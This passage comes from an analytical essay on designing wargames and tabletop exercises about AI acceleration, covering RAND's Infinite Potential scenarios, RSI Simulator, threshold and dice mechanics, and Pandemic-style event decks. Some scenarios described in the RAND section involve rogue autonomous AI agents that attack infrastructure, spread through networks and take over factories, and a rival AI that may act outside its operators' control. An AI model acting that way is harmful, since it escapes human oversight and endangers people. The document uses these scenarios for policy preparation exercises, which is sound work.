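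A loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the pace of improvement. The paper's figure of 9% a point corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. At that strength, every 1% of improvement from people and chips leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the inputs kept growing steadily, capability would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, and then stay at that rate. METR's figure of 1.9 is consistent with this. A self-sustaining loop would make the line keep getting steeper, whereas Rodriguez describes a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025.

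Other evidence from the assessment suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model were four index points ahead, that doubling would mean a 19% productivity gain per point, which is above the threshold. But these were informal polls, and researchers are only one input to research. If they account for a third of research costs, making them 19% more productive increases the whole effort by only about 6%.

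Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo had judged events to be well behind the scenario. In the scenario, overall AI progress reaches twice its normal pace in January 2027, so METR's estimate for October would put events about three months ahead. Counting only the 80% that METR attributes to AI reduces the speedup to about 1.7 and removes most of that lead.

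This evidence gives a designer a starting point but not a growth rule. An exercise set in late 2026 should open with AI already speeding up research considerably. The designer still has to judge whether the total after that is 0.8 or 1.2, and METR's note on the paper does not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Project Basilisk: rules that carry a message

Project Basilisk, another single-player game about running an AI company, uses its numbers for a different purpose. The player is the chief executive of a laboratory racing to build AGI, where only first place counts. To stay ahead, the player must decide whether to cut safety work, ignore where training data came from, or play down warning signs to keep investors happy.

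The designer planned detailed systems for the economy, research and alignment, but realised about halfway through that simulating the whole world would take more time and skill than one person had. From then on, the designer prioritised the message first, then education, balance and fun, in that order. Players were supposed to discover the moral through their actions, so the rules only had to make safety and speed conflict and didn't have to predict how fast AI would improve.

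Many players disliked the first version, and nearly two-thirds left within five minutes. After a day, fewer than 1% had finished the game, which was meant to last about 80 minutes. Almost half of those who left had clicked around without working out what to do. The designer added a tutorial, and players who took it finished four times as often, though they may have been keener to begin with. The designer refused to turn the hard choices into ones where everybody wins, even though doing so would probably have kept more people playing.

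RSI Simulator's stated goal rewards only speed, so a player can become very good at timing purchases of compute without asking whether reaching AGI sooner is a good idea. Project Basilisk makes players face that question, but its designer chose the answer beforehand. A player who concludes that competition pushes companies to cut safety work has understood the game's rules but hasn't gained any evidence about real companies.

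### Resolving weak links by hand

A facilitator can't calculate elasticities for four teams while they wait. A laptop could do it between rounds, but players also need to understand why their research slowed down, or they can't respond sensibly. The weak-link idea is simple enough to use without a computer.

For example, each company could have three numbers, for AI research, compute and data. Its progress each turn is the lowest of the three, and it adds that progress to its AI research number. A company that starts with 2, 6 and 8 advances by 2 in the first turn and 4 in the second. AI research is then at 8, so compute becomes the lowest number and the explosion stops, with the company advancing by 6 every turn from then on. If it doubles its compute to 12, it can advance by 8 a turn, limited by its data until it finds more. If an embargo instead cuts its compute from 6 to 3, its progress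 halves at once. The rule takes a few seconds to apply and gives governments a reason to care about chips, but no published game uses exactly this rule.

Taking the lowest number assumes that one input can't replace another at all, which is stricter than the evidence supports. A facilitator who thinks good researchers can partly make up for missing chips could average the two lowest numbers instead.

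RSI Simulator could also prepare people for a four-hour group exercise, in which they get only one attempt. Its players have averaged nearly three attempts each, so many have been able to lose, work out why and try again. Participants who had played it at home would arrive with some idea of why adding researchers doesn't always speed up research.

Project Basilisk would contribute a painful decision, and the weak-link rule can create one if safety research also needs compute. In the first two turns of the example, the company can set aside 2 of its 6 units of compute for safety without slowing down, because AI research is already limiting its progress. From the third turn on, setting aside 2 units reduces its progress by a third. In Intelligence Rising, growing talent gives companies a reason to leave safety until the end, but here safety research slows progress least at the beginning, before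 anyone feels much need for it.

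## RAND's games: starting after the jump, or playing through development

In Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 exercise and RSI Simulator, AI improves during play through a talent bonus, a schedule or a set of elasticities. RAND's "Day After" exercises instead start after an AI has gained a dangerous or valuable ability, and players spend about two hours advising a government or another institution on what to do. Because the jump in capability happens before play begins, the game needs no research rule to produce it, and the jump can't end the game early.

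The method predates current AI. It was used in studies of nuclear proliferation and intelligence before RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* applied it to attacks on information systems. The AGI exercises run on a RAND platform called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who writes about the platform for RAND, says its central question is whether human institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build.

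Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, start with a crisis because they doubt that the American government will deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. The effects of AGI could be very large, but nobody can foresee them in much detail, so they expect policy to develop in response to incidents. They use the exercises to identify the plans and capabilities that officials would wish they had when an incident occurs.

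### Two briefings instead of a research track

A session has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They often play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President in emergencies, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on the crisis and answers questions. The group then discusses its objectives, the options its fictional staff have drawn up, and the possible consequences of each option.

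In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, of events that no player caused. The players deliberate again, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendations. Notetakers record the questions that divided the group, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished already existed.

In Robot Insurgency, for example, players first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

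The players' first decision depended more on who the attacker was than on how capable the AI was. They considered an attack by China an act of war that would require the United States to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Against a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, but a few steps made sense in either case, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

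The AI's abilities don't have to improve between the two briefings, because the important change is in what the players know. RAND also writes the scenario beforehand, so a group that recommends shutting down every vulnerable system in the first turn will still hear in the second that the agents have spread. The fixed scenario makes sessions easier to compare than those of Intelligence Rising, where every group creates a different world, but it means the exercise can't show whether the shutdown would have worked.

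A second briefing can also remove a solution the players were relying on. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions where senior officials played Cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The second turn introduced an equally capable competitor with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT, though neither model had become more capable.

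### Cyber Surprise: a rival's AI closes the doors

Cyber Surprise begins when American intelligence learns that China has developed an AI system called LING MAO, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's findings. The fictional system automates software engineering tasks, such as analysing code, writing it and repairing security flaws. As it comes online, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks, because weaknesses that American spies could once exploit are disappearing at unprecedented speed.

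Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Crippling cyber disruption in Taiwan, just before a major typhoon, threatens the island's chip production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, the AI may be acting outside its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

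The players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. Many still recommended aggressive action, either sabotaging the system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Players also repeatedly called for plans to protect infrastructure, manage economic disruption and coordinate with allies.

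In this exercise, players experience the speed of AI by losing options. For example, if the United States started with 100 ways into Chinese networks and LING MAO closed 20% of the remaining ones each day, 51 would be left after three days and 21 after a week. A government that spent that week working out who was behind the attacks would lose almost four-fifths of its access. A designer could put this countdown on a card to give players a strong sense of fast progress without a research track.

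Such a countdown would also push players towards attacking, since they would lose some access each day they waited. To give them a reason to wait, the facilitator could let the evidence about the attacker improve each day. The players would then have to decide how much access to give up for a better chance of blaming the right party.

### A leap in ability or a well-kept secret?

The players first notice LING MAO when it starts to shut them out. China could have been improving it steadily in secret for two years, or its abilities could have leapt in the past month. The players would get the same briefing either way, so people who disagree about whether AI progress will be smooth can still play together. A leap last month would be a reason to worry about another next month, but the session ends before that difference matters.

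Software engineering is also the ability that starts the intelligence explosion in the AI 2027 exercise. If LING MAO could speed up Chinese AI research as well as repair code, the players would have another reason to hurry, because a better successor would soon replace it. The newsletter's account of Cyber Surprise mentions no such loop, and a week is a short time for one to matter. *AI 2027* gives a progress multiplier of 4 for March 2027 and 25 for August, so a week would bring about a month's worth of unassisted algorithmic progress in March and nearly six months' worth in August.

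Players also assume that technology, politics and security weaknesses are much as they are today unless the scenario specifies otherwise, which makes the jump look sharper than it might be. RAND usually sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future, though Robot Insurgency, first played in spring 2025, takes place in late 2025 or early 2026.

But if AI had improved gradually over those months, defenders would probably have better tools as well. Companies might have repaired some of the weaknesses, and officials might have learned from smaller incidents. Holding everything else constant turns even a gradual advance into a shock. This saves a lot of explanation in a two-hour session, but it could lead players to underestimate how well prepared the world would be.

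Players disagreed on a related question in Viral Uplift, where the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that their recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI only amplifies existing threats, current defences may be adequate once governments expand them enough, but if it makes entirely new kinds of attack possible, governments may need different defences.

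### Two Moonshots: how much time is left?

Players bring their own beliefs about takeoff to Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

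The players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and what would follow if it were true. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

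Players who agree about China, the company and the dangers of AI might still give the President different advice if they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Suppose an emergency order takes two weeks, a new law nine months and an agreement with China 18 months. A player who expects superintelligence eight months after the game opens, as in the AI 2027 exercise, would see time only for the emergency order. A player who expects the same change to take three years could pursue all three.

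Differing definitions of AGI can hide this disagreement. Predd and colleagues found that players' views about the time available depended on what they meant by the term. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require an AI to match humans at every intellectual task, while others focus on its ability to rapidly become superhuman. A player who uses the second kind of definition has already assumed a fast takeoff. When the company announces AGI, one player may think it means the system is as good as an expert, while another may think an intelligence explosion is about to begin.

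RAND's exercise therefore has no rule for how fast AI capabilities grow, but each player's advice depends on an assumption about it. Before the discussion, a facilitator could ask everyone to write down how many months they expect between AGI and vastly superhuman AI. The group could then see which of its policy disagreements came from different expectations about speed.

The six runs can't show that beliefs about time caused the recommendations. A player who already favours confrontation may find it convenient to believe there is no time for diplomacy. An organiser could test this by telling three groups that experts expect superintelligence within eight months and three other groups that experts expect it within ten years, keeping the briefings otherwise identical. Girven hopes the exercises will reveal "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates", which would require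 sessions that differ in pace but little else.

The players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. In RSI Simulator, a player who buys data when the shortage is in compute sees progress stall. Two Moonshots has no model of research, so its players can finish the session without learning whether their remedy would have sped up progress.

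### Fifty-two runs, and what they can support

By the time RAND published its first Infinite Potential report in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages 13 or 14 players per run.

Later RAND reports combine scenarios. One synthesis covers 26 games with five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one for Europe and one for the Korean Peninsula. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, but from two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* collects games played or set in Europe. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses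 before attacking AI infrastructure.

| Scenario or collection | Sessions | When they took place | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | 50 |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Before mid-October 2025 | — |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | — |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Before April 2026 | 119 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | — |
| Synthesis of five scenarios | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | — |
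| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Typically 10–16 per session |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | — |
| European exercises on cyber misuse | 3 | — | 15–20 per session |

Dashes mark figures missing from RAND's public summaries or, for Cyber Surprise, from the newsletter's account. Six runs of ten to 16 players would involve 60 to 96 people. The rows don't add up to a total number of games, because the collections overlap in dates and share some scenarios.

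The makeup of the groups also varied a lot. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth session, which had no analysts. In the third session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. All four groups nevertheless questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a wide scale. Only two groups chose to discuss how the public would react.

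Agreement among such different groups is decent evidence that a real committee would also ask about shutdowns, but weaker evidence about what it should do. Every group considered courses of action that RAND had written for its fictional staff and adjusted slightly between sessions. A good option missing from the briefing might never have come up, however many times RAND ran the exercise.

### The choices that came before

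Starting a game after the jump leaves out the decisions that might have changed it. In Cyber Surprise, an agreement on cyber AI might have prevented China from building LING MAO, tighter controls on chips might have delayed it, and better intelligence might have revealed it months earlier. Players can't test any of these measures, because when the game begins the United States has already failed at them or never tried them.

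In some sessions, the facilitator asks players to "backcast", or work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or made it less harmful. In two Robot Insurgency sessions, this led players to consider shutdown switches for networked products, though they raised concerns about security and civil rights. The switches might also fail on machines that an attacker had already compromised, so some players suggested building in physical switches.

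But backcasting gives players the benefit of hindsight. Suppose a government faces ten equally likely dangers and can prepare for only three. Before the crisis, it has a 30% chance of preparing for the right one. Players looking back from Robot Insurgency know that the danger was rogue AI agents, so they will prepare for it every time. They can also recommend a new capability without giving up another, which makes preparation look easier than it is.

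To test earlier choices properly, an organiser would have to start the game a year or two before the crisis and not promise the players that it will happen. Players might limit chip sales, spend more on intelligence or write emergency plans, and LING MAO would appear early, late or never depending on what they chose.

Some of RAND's recommendations would work well as choices in this kind of run-up. After the economic games, for example, RAND recommended emergency fiscal tools that governments authorise in advance and activate when job losses cross a threshold. In a longer game, players could spend an action authorising these tools in a quiet year, so that they take effect immediately during an explosion, when there is no time to negotiate. But the designer would again need a rule for when the jump comes, which the Day After method makes unnecessary.

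### Tsunami and Breakwater: playing through development

Another RAND game, Tsunami, covers the period when states develop AGI and integrate it into their societies. It explores the decisions national leaders make about AGI while also dealing with economic, military and cultural challenges. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) discusses how AGI might change relations between states and draws lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

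RAND's public summary gives no rule for how AI advances in Tsunami, so calling the game's progress endogenous or scripted would be a guess. The summary also leaves out the number and length of turns, any acceleration or threshold, and the design lessons themselves.

Modeling integration, as Tsunami does, is useful no matter how AI advances in the game. A research track records what an AI can do, but a country's power also depends on whether its army, companies and public use it. A state with a slightly weaker system could gain more than a rival with a better one by adopting it sooner. Deployment also takes time even when research is very fast, so players still have decisions to make after AGI exists. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, deploying the final system ends the game.

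A more recent RAND game, Breakwater, examines when the United States or China might resort to cyberattacks or military force while they are still racing to AGI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that one or both countries might attack the other's AI industry to secure a lead or stop its rival from reaching AGI first. In Cyber Surprise, by contrast, many players wanted to sabotage a system that already existed.

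RAND also designed Breakwater to study how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect strategy and willingness to take risks. In Two Moonshots, those beliefs emerged from the players' discussions. RAND's public summary of Breakwater contains no growth rule either, but a designer has to decide more than the growth rule, because players also act on what they believe about growth. A team that expects its rival to set off an intelligence explosion next turn may attack now, even if the rival's research is advancing by one step a turn and would have kept doing so.

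A designer could explore this by giving each team a private forecast. For example, the American team might read that China will reach AGI in two turns, while the Chinese team reads that China will need six. Only the facilitator would know the true date. If the Americans attacked on the first turn, the players could later compare the American forecast with the true date and discuss what evidence would have persuaded the Americans to wait.

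## Thresholds, random draws and facilitator events as sources of surprise

Giving each team a private forecast of its rival's breakthrough only works if the breakthrough has a true date in the game, so the designer has to choose what triggers the jump in AI capability. With a visible threshold, the jump happens when a team reaches a level printed in the rules. A hidden threshold works the same way, except that only the facilitator knows the level. With a random draw, dice or cards determine each turn whether the jump happens. With an inject, the facilitator announces the jump.

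| Device | Who can foresee the jump | Whether players' choices affect it | Whether another session can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible threshold | Everyone | Yes, because faster research brings it sooner | The level repeats, but the date depends on the players |
| Hidden threshold | The facilitator knows the level, but not when a team will reach it | Yes, though players can't tell how close they are | Yes, if the facilitator uses the same level again |
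| Random draw | Nobody | Only if the rules tie the odds to their choices | The odds repeat, but the result usually doesn't |
| Inject | The facilitator | No, if the facilitator fixes it before play | Yes, if the facilitator follows a script |

Visible thresholds cause the least surprise. Players of Intelligence Rising, for example, can watch global stability fall towards zero, the level at which everyone loses. Similarly, suppose a company's research gains double once it reaches 9 on a visible research track. If it is at 5 and moves up one step a turn, its rivals have four turns to negotiate or prepare an attack. The doubling is still a discontinuity because progress breaks from the earlier trend, even though everyone saw it coming.

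That foresight changes how people play. Avin and colleagues found that players reached safety agreements more easily when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. A printed threshold shows everyone exactly how near that threat is. But it may also make agreement too easy, because players can promise to stop at 8, while real governments don't know which level to write into a treaty.

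### A threshold that only the facilitator knows

A hidden threshold removes that knowledge. Suppose the facilitator secretly picks a number from 6 to 12, with all seven equally likely. A company starts at 5 and moves up one step each turn. The table compares this with a random draw each turn that has a 1 in 7 chance of causing a jump. Both sets of odds are illustrative.

| Turn | Hidden threshold: chance of a jump now, if none so far | Hidden threshold: chance of a jump by this turn | Random draw: chance of a jump now, if none so far | Random draw: chance of a jump by this turn |
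|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 14% | 1/7 | 14% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 29% | 1/7 | 27% |
| 3 | 1/5 | 43% | 1/7 | 37% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 57% | 1/7 | 46% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 71% | 1/7 | 54% |
| 6 | 1/2 | 86% | 1/7 | 60% |
| 7 | Certain | 100% | 1/7 | 66% |

The hidden threshold and the random draw look alike at first, as the growth rules did. By the seventh turn, the company is certain to have crossed the threshold, but with the random draw there is still a 34% chance that no jump has happened.

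With the hidden threshold, each turn without a jump makes one more likely on the next turn, whereas players learn nothing about the next random draw from earlier ones.

This depends on how much the players know. If the facilitator tells them the range, they can work out the odds in the table. If they instead think there is only a 50% chance that the game has a hidden threshold, they would put the chance of a jump at 7% on the first turn. After six quiet turns, they would still put it at only 12.5%, because the lack of a jump is also evidence that there is no threshold. A facilitator who knows the threshold must be at 12 would know that a jump is certain on the next turn. People outside the game could be in a similar position if they can't tell whether steady AI progress means that a jump is overdue or that none is coming.

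A pause also prevents a jump under a hidden threshold but not under a random draw made every turn. If the company stops at 8 for two turns, it can't cross the threshold, but the draws still give a 27% chance of a jump over those turns. Players would learn from the threshold that pausing makes them safer, and from the draws that it only wastes time. To avoid teaching the second lesson by accident, a designer can make the draw once per research step instead of once per turn.

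Racing doesn't change the total risk of reaching a given level, but it removes chances to stop. A company that goes from level 5 to level 8 has a 43% chance of crossing the hidden threshold whether it takes one turn or three, but if it takes three, it can look at the results after each step and reconsider.

When several companies share one hidden threshold, the first to cross it also reveals it to the others. A rival at 7 that sees the leader jump at 9 knows it has two steps left. It might hurry to catch up or ask for a treaty based on the now-known threshold. If each company has its own random draw, the rival can't infer from the leader's jump when its own will come.

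### Playing the same surprise again

An organiser who wants to compare groups can seal the threshold in an envelope and use the same number for each group. If one group then reaches the jump two turns after another, the delay comes from the groups' research decisions or dice rolls. If the facilitator picks a new number for each group, one might get 6 and the next 12, and much of the difference between their sessions would come from which number they happened to get.

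Random draws can be repeatable too. The organiser can roll for every turn before the first session, write down the results and use the same list with every group. Players cannot foresee the jump, but it comes on the same turn in each session. This makes the jump a scripted inject whose turn was chosen by dice.

A scripted crisis such as Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, needs new players for each run because former participants would know what was coming.

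### Why a bigger laboratory rolls more predictably

Research dice are already a source of surprise in many games. If a project rolls one die per unit of talent, at Intelligence Rising's success rate of one in three, then three dice average one success, with a standard deviation (roughly how far a typical result falls from the average) of 0.8. Thirty dice average ten successes, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

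The bigger project's results vary more in absolute terms but much less relative to their average. The standard deviation is 82% of the average for the small project, which rolls three dice, and 26% for the bigger one, which rolls 30. The small project has a 30% chance of achieving nothing and a 26% chance of at least doubling its expected result. The bigger project's chance of at least doubling its expected result is about 1 in 5,000.

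Under these rules, an intelligence explosion would become less surprising as it went on. Luck could speed up or slow down the company's first steps, but once AI had multiplied its research capacity, its progress would stay close to the average. Players could therefore plan for the most dramatic part of the scenario more confidently than for the quiet years before it.

This is partly realistic. A laboratory with hundreds of separate projects can expect some to fail and others to succeed, so its total output should be steadier than a small laboratory's. But rolling a separate die for each researcher assumes that their successes are unrelated. Thousands of copies of one AI model may share the same blind spots, and many projects may depend on the same training run or new idea, so they could all succeed or fail together.

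A designer can represent this by limiting the number of dice and making each one worth more. Three dice worth ten successes each also average ten successes, but with a standard deviation of 8.2. Like the small laboratory, the large one then has a 30% chance of achieving nothing and a 26% chance of at least doubling its expected result. Ten dice worth three successes each are a compromise, with about a 2% chance of at least doubling the expected result. Average growth is the same in every version, so the designer can set the pace and the amount of surprise separately.

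A random event that doubles the company's progress is another option, but it also raises the company's average progress. If a company rolls an extra die and doubles its successes on a 6, its average rises by a sixth, so the designer would have to reduce its ordinary progress slightly to keep the same pace.

### Pandemic: crises that speed up

In the board game Pandemic, players work together to cure four diseases before the diseases overrun the world. Matt Leacock's *Pandemic Rules* make crises certain but their timing unpredictable. Every turn, a player draws two cards from a shared deck that contains a few epidemic cards. To prepare a normal game, the players divide this deck into five piles, shuffle one epidemic card into each and stack the piles. An introductory game has four epidemic cards, and the hardest version has six.

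The full set has 59 cards, including the six epidemics. Two or four players start with eight cards between them, which leaves 45 ordinary cards to divide among five piles. Each pile has nine of these and one epidemic, and lasts five turns. The chance of drawing the epidemic is 1 in 5 on a pile's first turn, 1 in 4 on the second if it hasn't appeared, and so on until it is certain on the fifth. This is the same pattern as a hidden threshold, except that players approach it by taking turns instead of doing research.

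Two epidemics can come on consecutive turns or as many as nine turns apart, but dividing the deck prevents the longest gaps and the tightest clusters. If the players shuffled all five epidemics into the whole deck instead, 31% of games would have none in the first five turns, and some would have several close together.

When a player draws an epidemic, the group first moves the infection-rate marker up one space. This marker shows how many infection cards a player draws at the end of each turn, and it starts at two. The group then takes the bottom card of the infection deck and adds three disease cubes to the city on it. Finally, they shuffle the used infection cards, including that one, and put them back on top of the deck.

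The last step makes the diseases return to the same cities. Suppose the first epidemic comes on the third turn. The players drew nine infection cards during setup and four in the first two turns, and the epidemic adds one, so the next 14 cards will all name cities that a disease has already reached. If the second epidemic comes on the sixth turn, and the players have drawn two infection cards a turn in between, only seven cards go back on top, and the diseases return to those seven cities first.

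A city can hold three cubes of one colour. If the players have to add a fourth, an outbreak occurs instead, which adds a cube to every neighbouring city and can cause further outbreaks there. Later epidemics therefore do more damage if the players neglect cities early on.

The game can still continue through several crises. *Pandemic Rules* sets defeat at the eighth outbreak, or earlier if the players run out of cubes or of cards to draw. Anyone may look through the used infection cards at any time, so the group knows which cities the next epidemic will bring back, and only its timing is a surprise. Players can't prevent the epidemic, but each gets four actions a turn and can use them to remove cubes before it comes.

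An AI exercise could borrow this structure. In a six-turn game, the facilitator could schedule one breakthrough in each pair of turns, with either turn equally likely. Each breakthrough would speed up research and return recent incidents to the top of an event deck. If the players had dealt with a cyberattack by issuing a statement, for example, they might face a worse one soon afterwards. They would have reason to fix problems properly during quiet turns, and the first breakthrough wouldn't end the game.

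However, Pandemic's acceleration isn't recursive self-improvement. Players draw two cards a turn however far the diseases have spread, so the spread doesn't bring the next epidemic sooner. To add feedback, a designer could have the facilitator draw one extra card for each company whose AI does most of its research. Breakthroughs would then come faster as companies automated, and an agreement to limit automation would slow them down. The designer would also need to cap the extra cards, or several companies could exhaust the deck in one turn.

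### Events in AI exercises

In Intelligence Rising, start-ups and outside breakthroughs enter the story as events, which makes up for the small number of players. Four teams can't represent everyone who does AI research, so it is realistic for some discoveries to come from outside them.

Surprises can also be political. Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game, and that races are very sensitive to changes of power there. Players know when an election will happen but not who will win, so they can prepare for it more easily than for most breakthroughs. A designer can put the election on the game's calendar and roll for the winner on that date. Teams making an agreement before the election would have to decide whether it would survive either result.

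*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes a larger exercise in which game masters could change variables and introduce random events during play. It was written after a playtest of The Endgame, a role-play by Scott Phoenix with about 40 players and three rounds. With so few rounds, a designer needs to set the odds of an event carefully. The hidden threshold from 6 to 12 would produce no jump in 57% of three-round games, so most groups would prepare for a jump that never happened. If the designer narrowed the range to 6 to 8, every company that advanced one step a round would cross the threshold by the end, but its players still wouldn't know in advance which round it would happen in.

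*No Man's Land*, a game from the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, takes a less direct approach. Its eight players run five AI companies and fill three posts in government and Congress. A television comedian has won the presidency by promising to replace all federal workers with AI within four years and then fire himself. The players must balance safety research against better technology, and employment against productivity, while the United States changes how it buys military equipment.

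Lux Capital says the game simulates "exponential improvement in AI". Its public description doesn't give a growth rate or explain what triggers an advance, and the firm offers the rules separately in a game kit. Exponential growth alone wouldn't produce a jump. If capability doubled every year, AI would be 16 times as capable by the end of the president's term, and players who knew the rate could plan for that from the start. The surprise in the public description comes from the election, which happens before the players make any decisions.

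### Are injected breakthroughs arbitrary?

Critics can reasonably call an inject arbitrary. If a company spends three turns building a lead and the facilitator then announces that an unknown laboratory has overtaken it, the company has lost its lead because of a decision by someone outside the contest. Its players may conclude that planning is pointless. The facilitator can also, deliberately or not, push the story towards the ending they expect through their injects.

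A facilitator's wish for drama can also bias the timing. Suppose a facilitator thinks a sudden breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening within the scenario's ten years, but introduces one in 90% of sessions because quiet sessions are dull. Almost every participant will experience a breakthrough, and few will know that the facilitator considers it unlikely. An inject meant to prepare them for uncertainty will therefore lead them to overestimate the odds.

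But real breakthroughs may arrive without warning. Avin and colleagues argue that role-play is most useful where large changes are possible, because forecasters can extrapolate small changes from the past, but step changes such as the discovery of electricity or the invention of the web are much harder to predict. A breakthrough that its inventors expected could still surprise a government with no access to their laboratory. A game without such surprises would give its players better information than the people they represent would have.

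People are also poor judges of which surprises are absurd. Avin and colleagues cite work by H. A. DeWeerd, who found that readers reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept events from history that they would have rejected as forecasts. Officers, politicians and executives played *No Man's Land* in February 2024, with a comedian as the president. Danny Crichton, who designed the game, points out that Elon Musk arrived a year later with DOGE, his programme to cut the federal workforce, which in Crichton's view had the same aim as an event in the game. This one match shows that an event can seem too silly for a serious exercise and still be worth preparing for, but it doesn't show that designers can predict shocks, since nobody counts the invented events that never happened.

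This defence justifies surprising the players, but not letting the facilitator choose events during play. Before the session, the facilitator can write a list of possible events, give each odds, and roll for when they happen. The players would be just as surprised, and the facilitator couldn't use an event to rescue a boring session or punish a team that was doing too well. The odds would still be guesses, but participants could examine them afterwards.

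Advance preparation also lets the facilitator give imperfect warnings. Suppose the facilitator has rolled in advance for a breakthrough with a 1 in 7 chance each turn. The facilitator tells the players a rumour one turn before every real breakthrough, and a false one before one in six of the other turns. Half of all rumours will then be true. A team that hears one has to decide whether to spend an action investigating, strike at once or ignore it. This is fairer than announcing a breakthrough without warning, and it gives teams a reason to gather intelligence.

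The facilitator should also be careful about how quickly an injected discovery takes effect. Avin and colleagues quote Roy Amara's observation that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A new training method might surprise everyone in March, but it would take time for companies to use it and for governments to feel its effects. The facilitator could reveal the discovery immediately and spread its benefits over two or three turns, leaving players time to share, steal or restrict the method.

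The acceptable amount of arbitrariness depends on what the organiser wants to learn. If the aim is to practise responding to a crisis, the players don't need to be able to prevent it, and a scripted inject lets every group practise the same response. If the organiser wants to know whether a policy could delay the jump, the players' decisions have to affect when it happens, so a threshold is a better choice.

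Players will trust any of these devices more if they can check it. After every session, Avin and colleagues reveal whatever they hid about the world during play, and ask players to record disagreements with how the facilitator resolved their actions. A facilitator could also open the sealed envelope then and show the list of events with their odds. Players who lost to an unexpected breakthrough could then see whether they had been unlucky or had ignored a warning.
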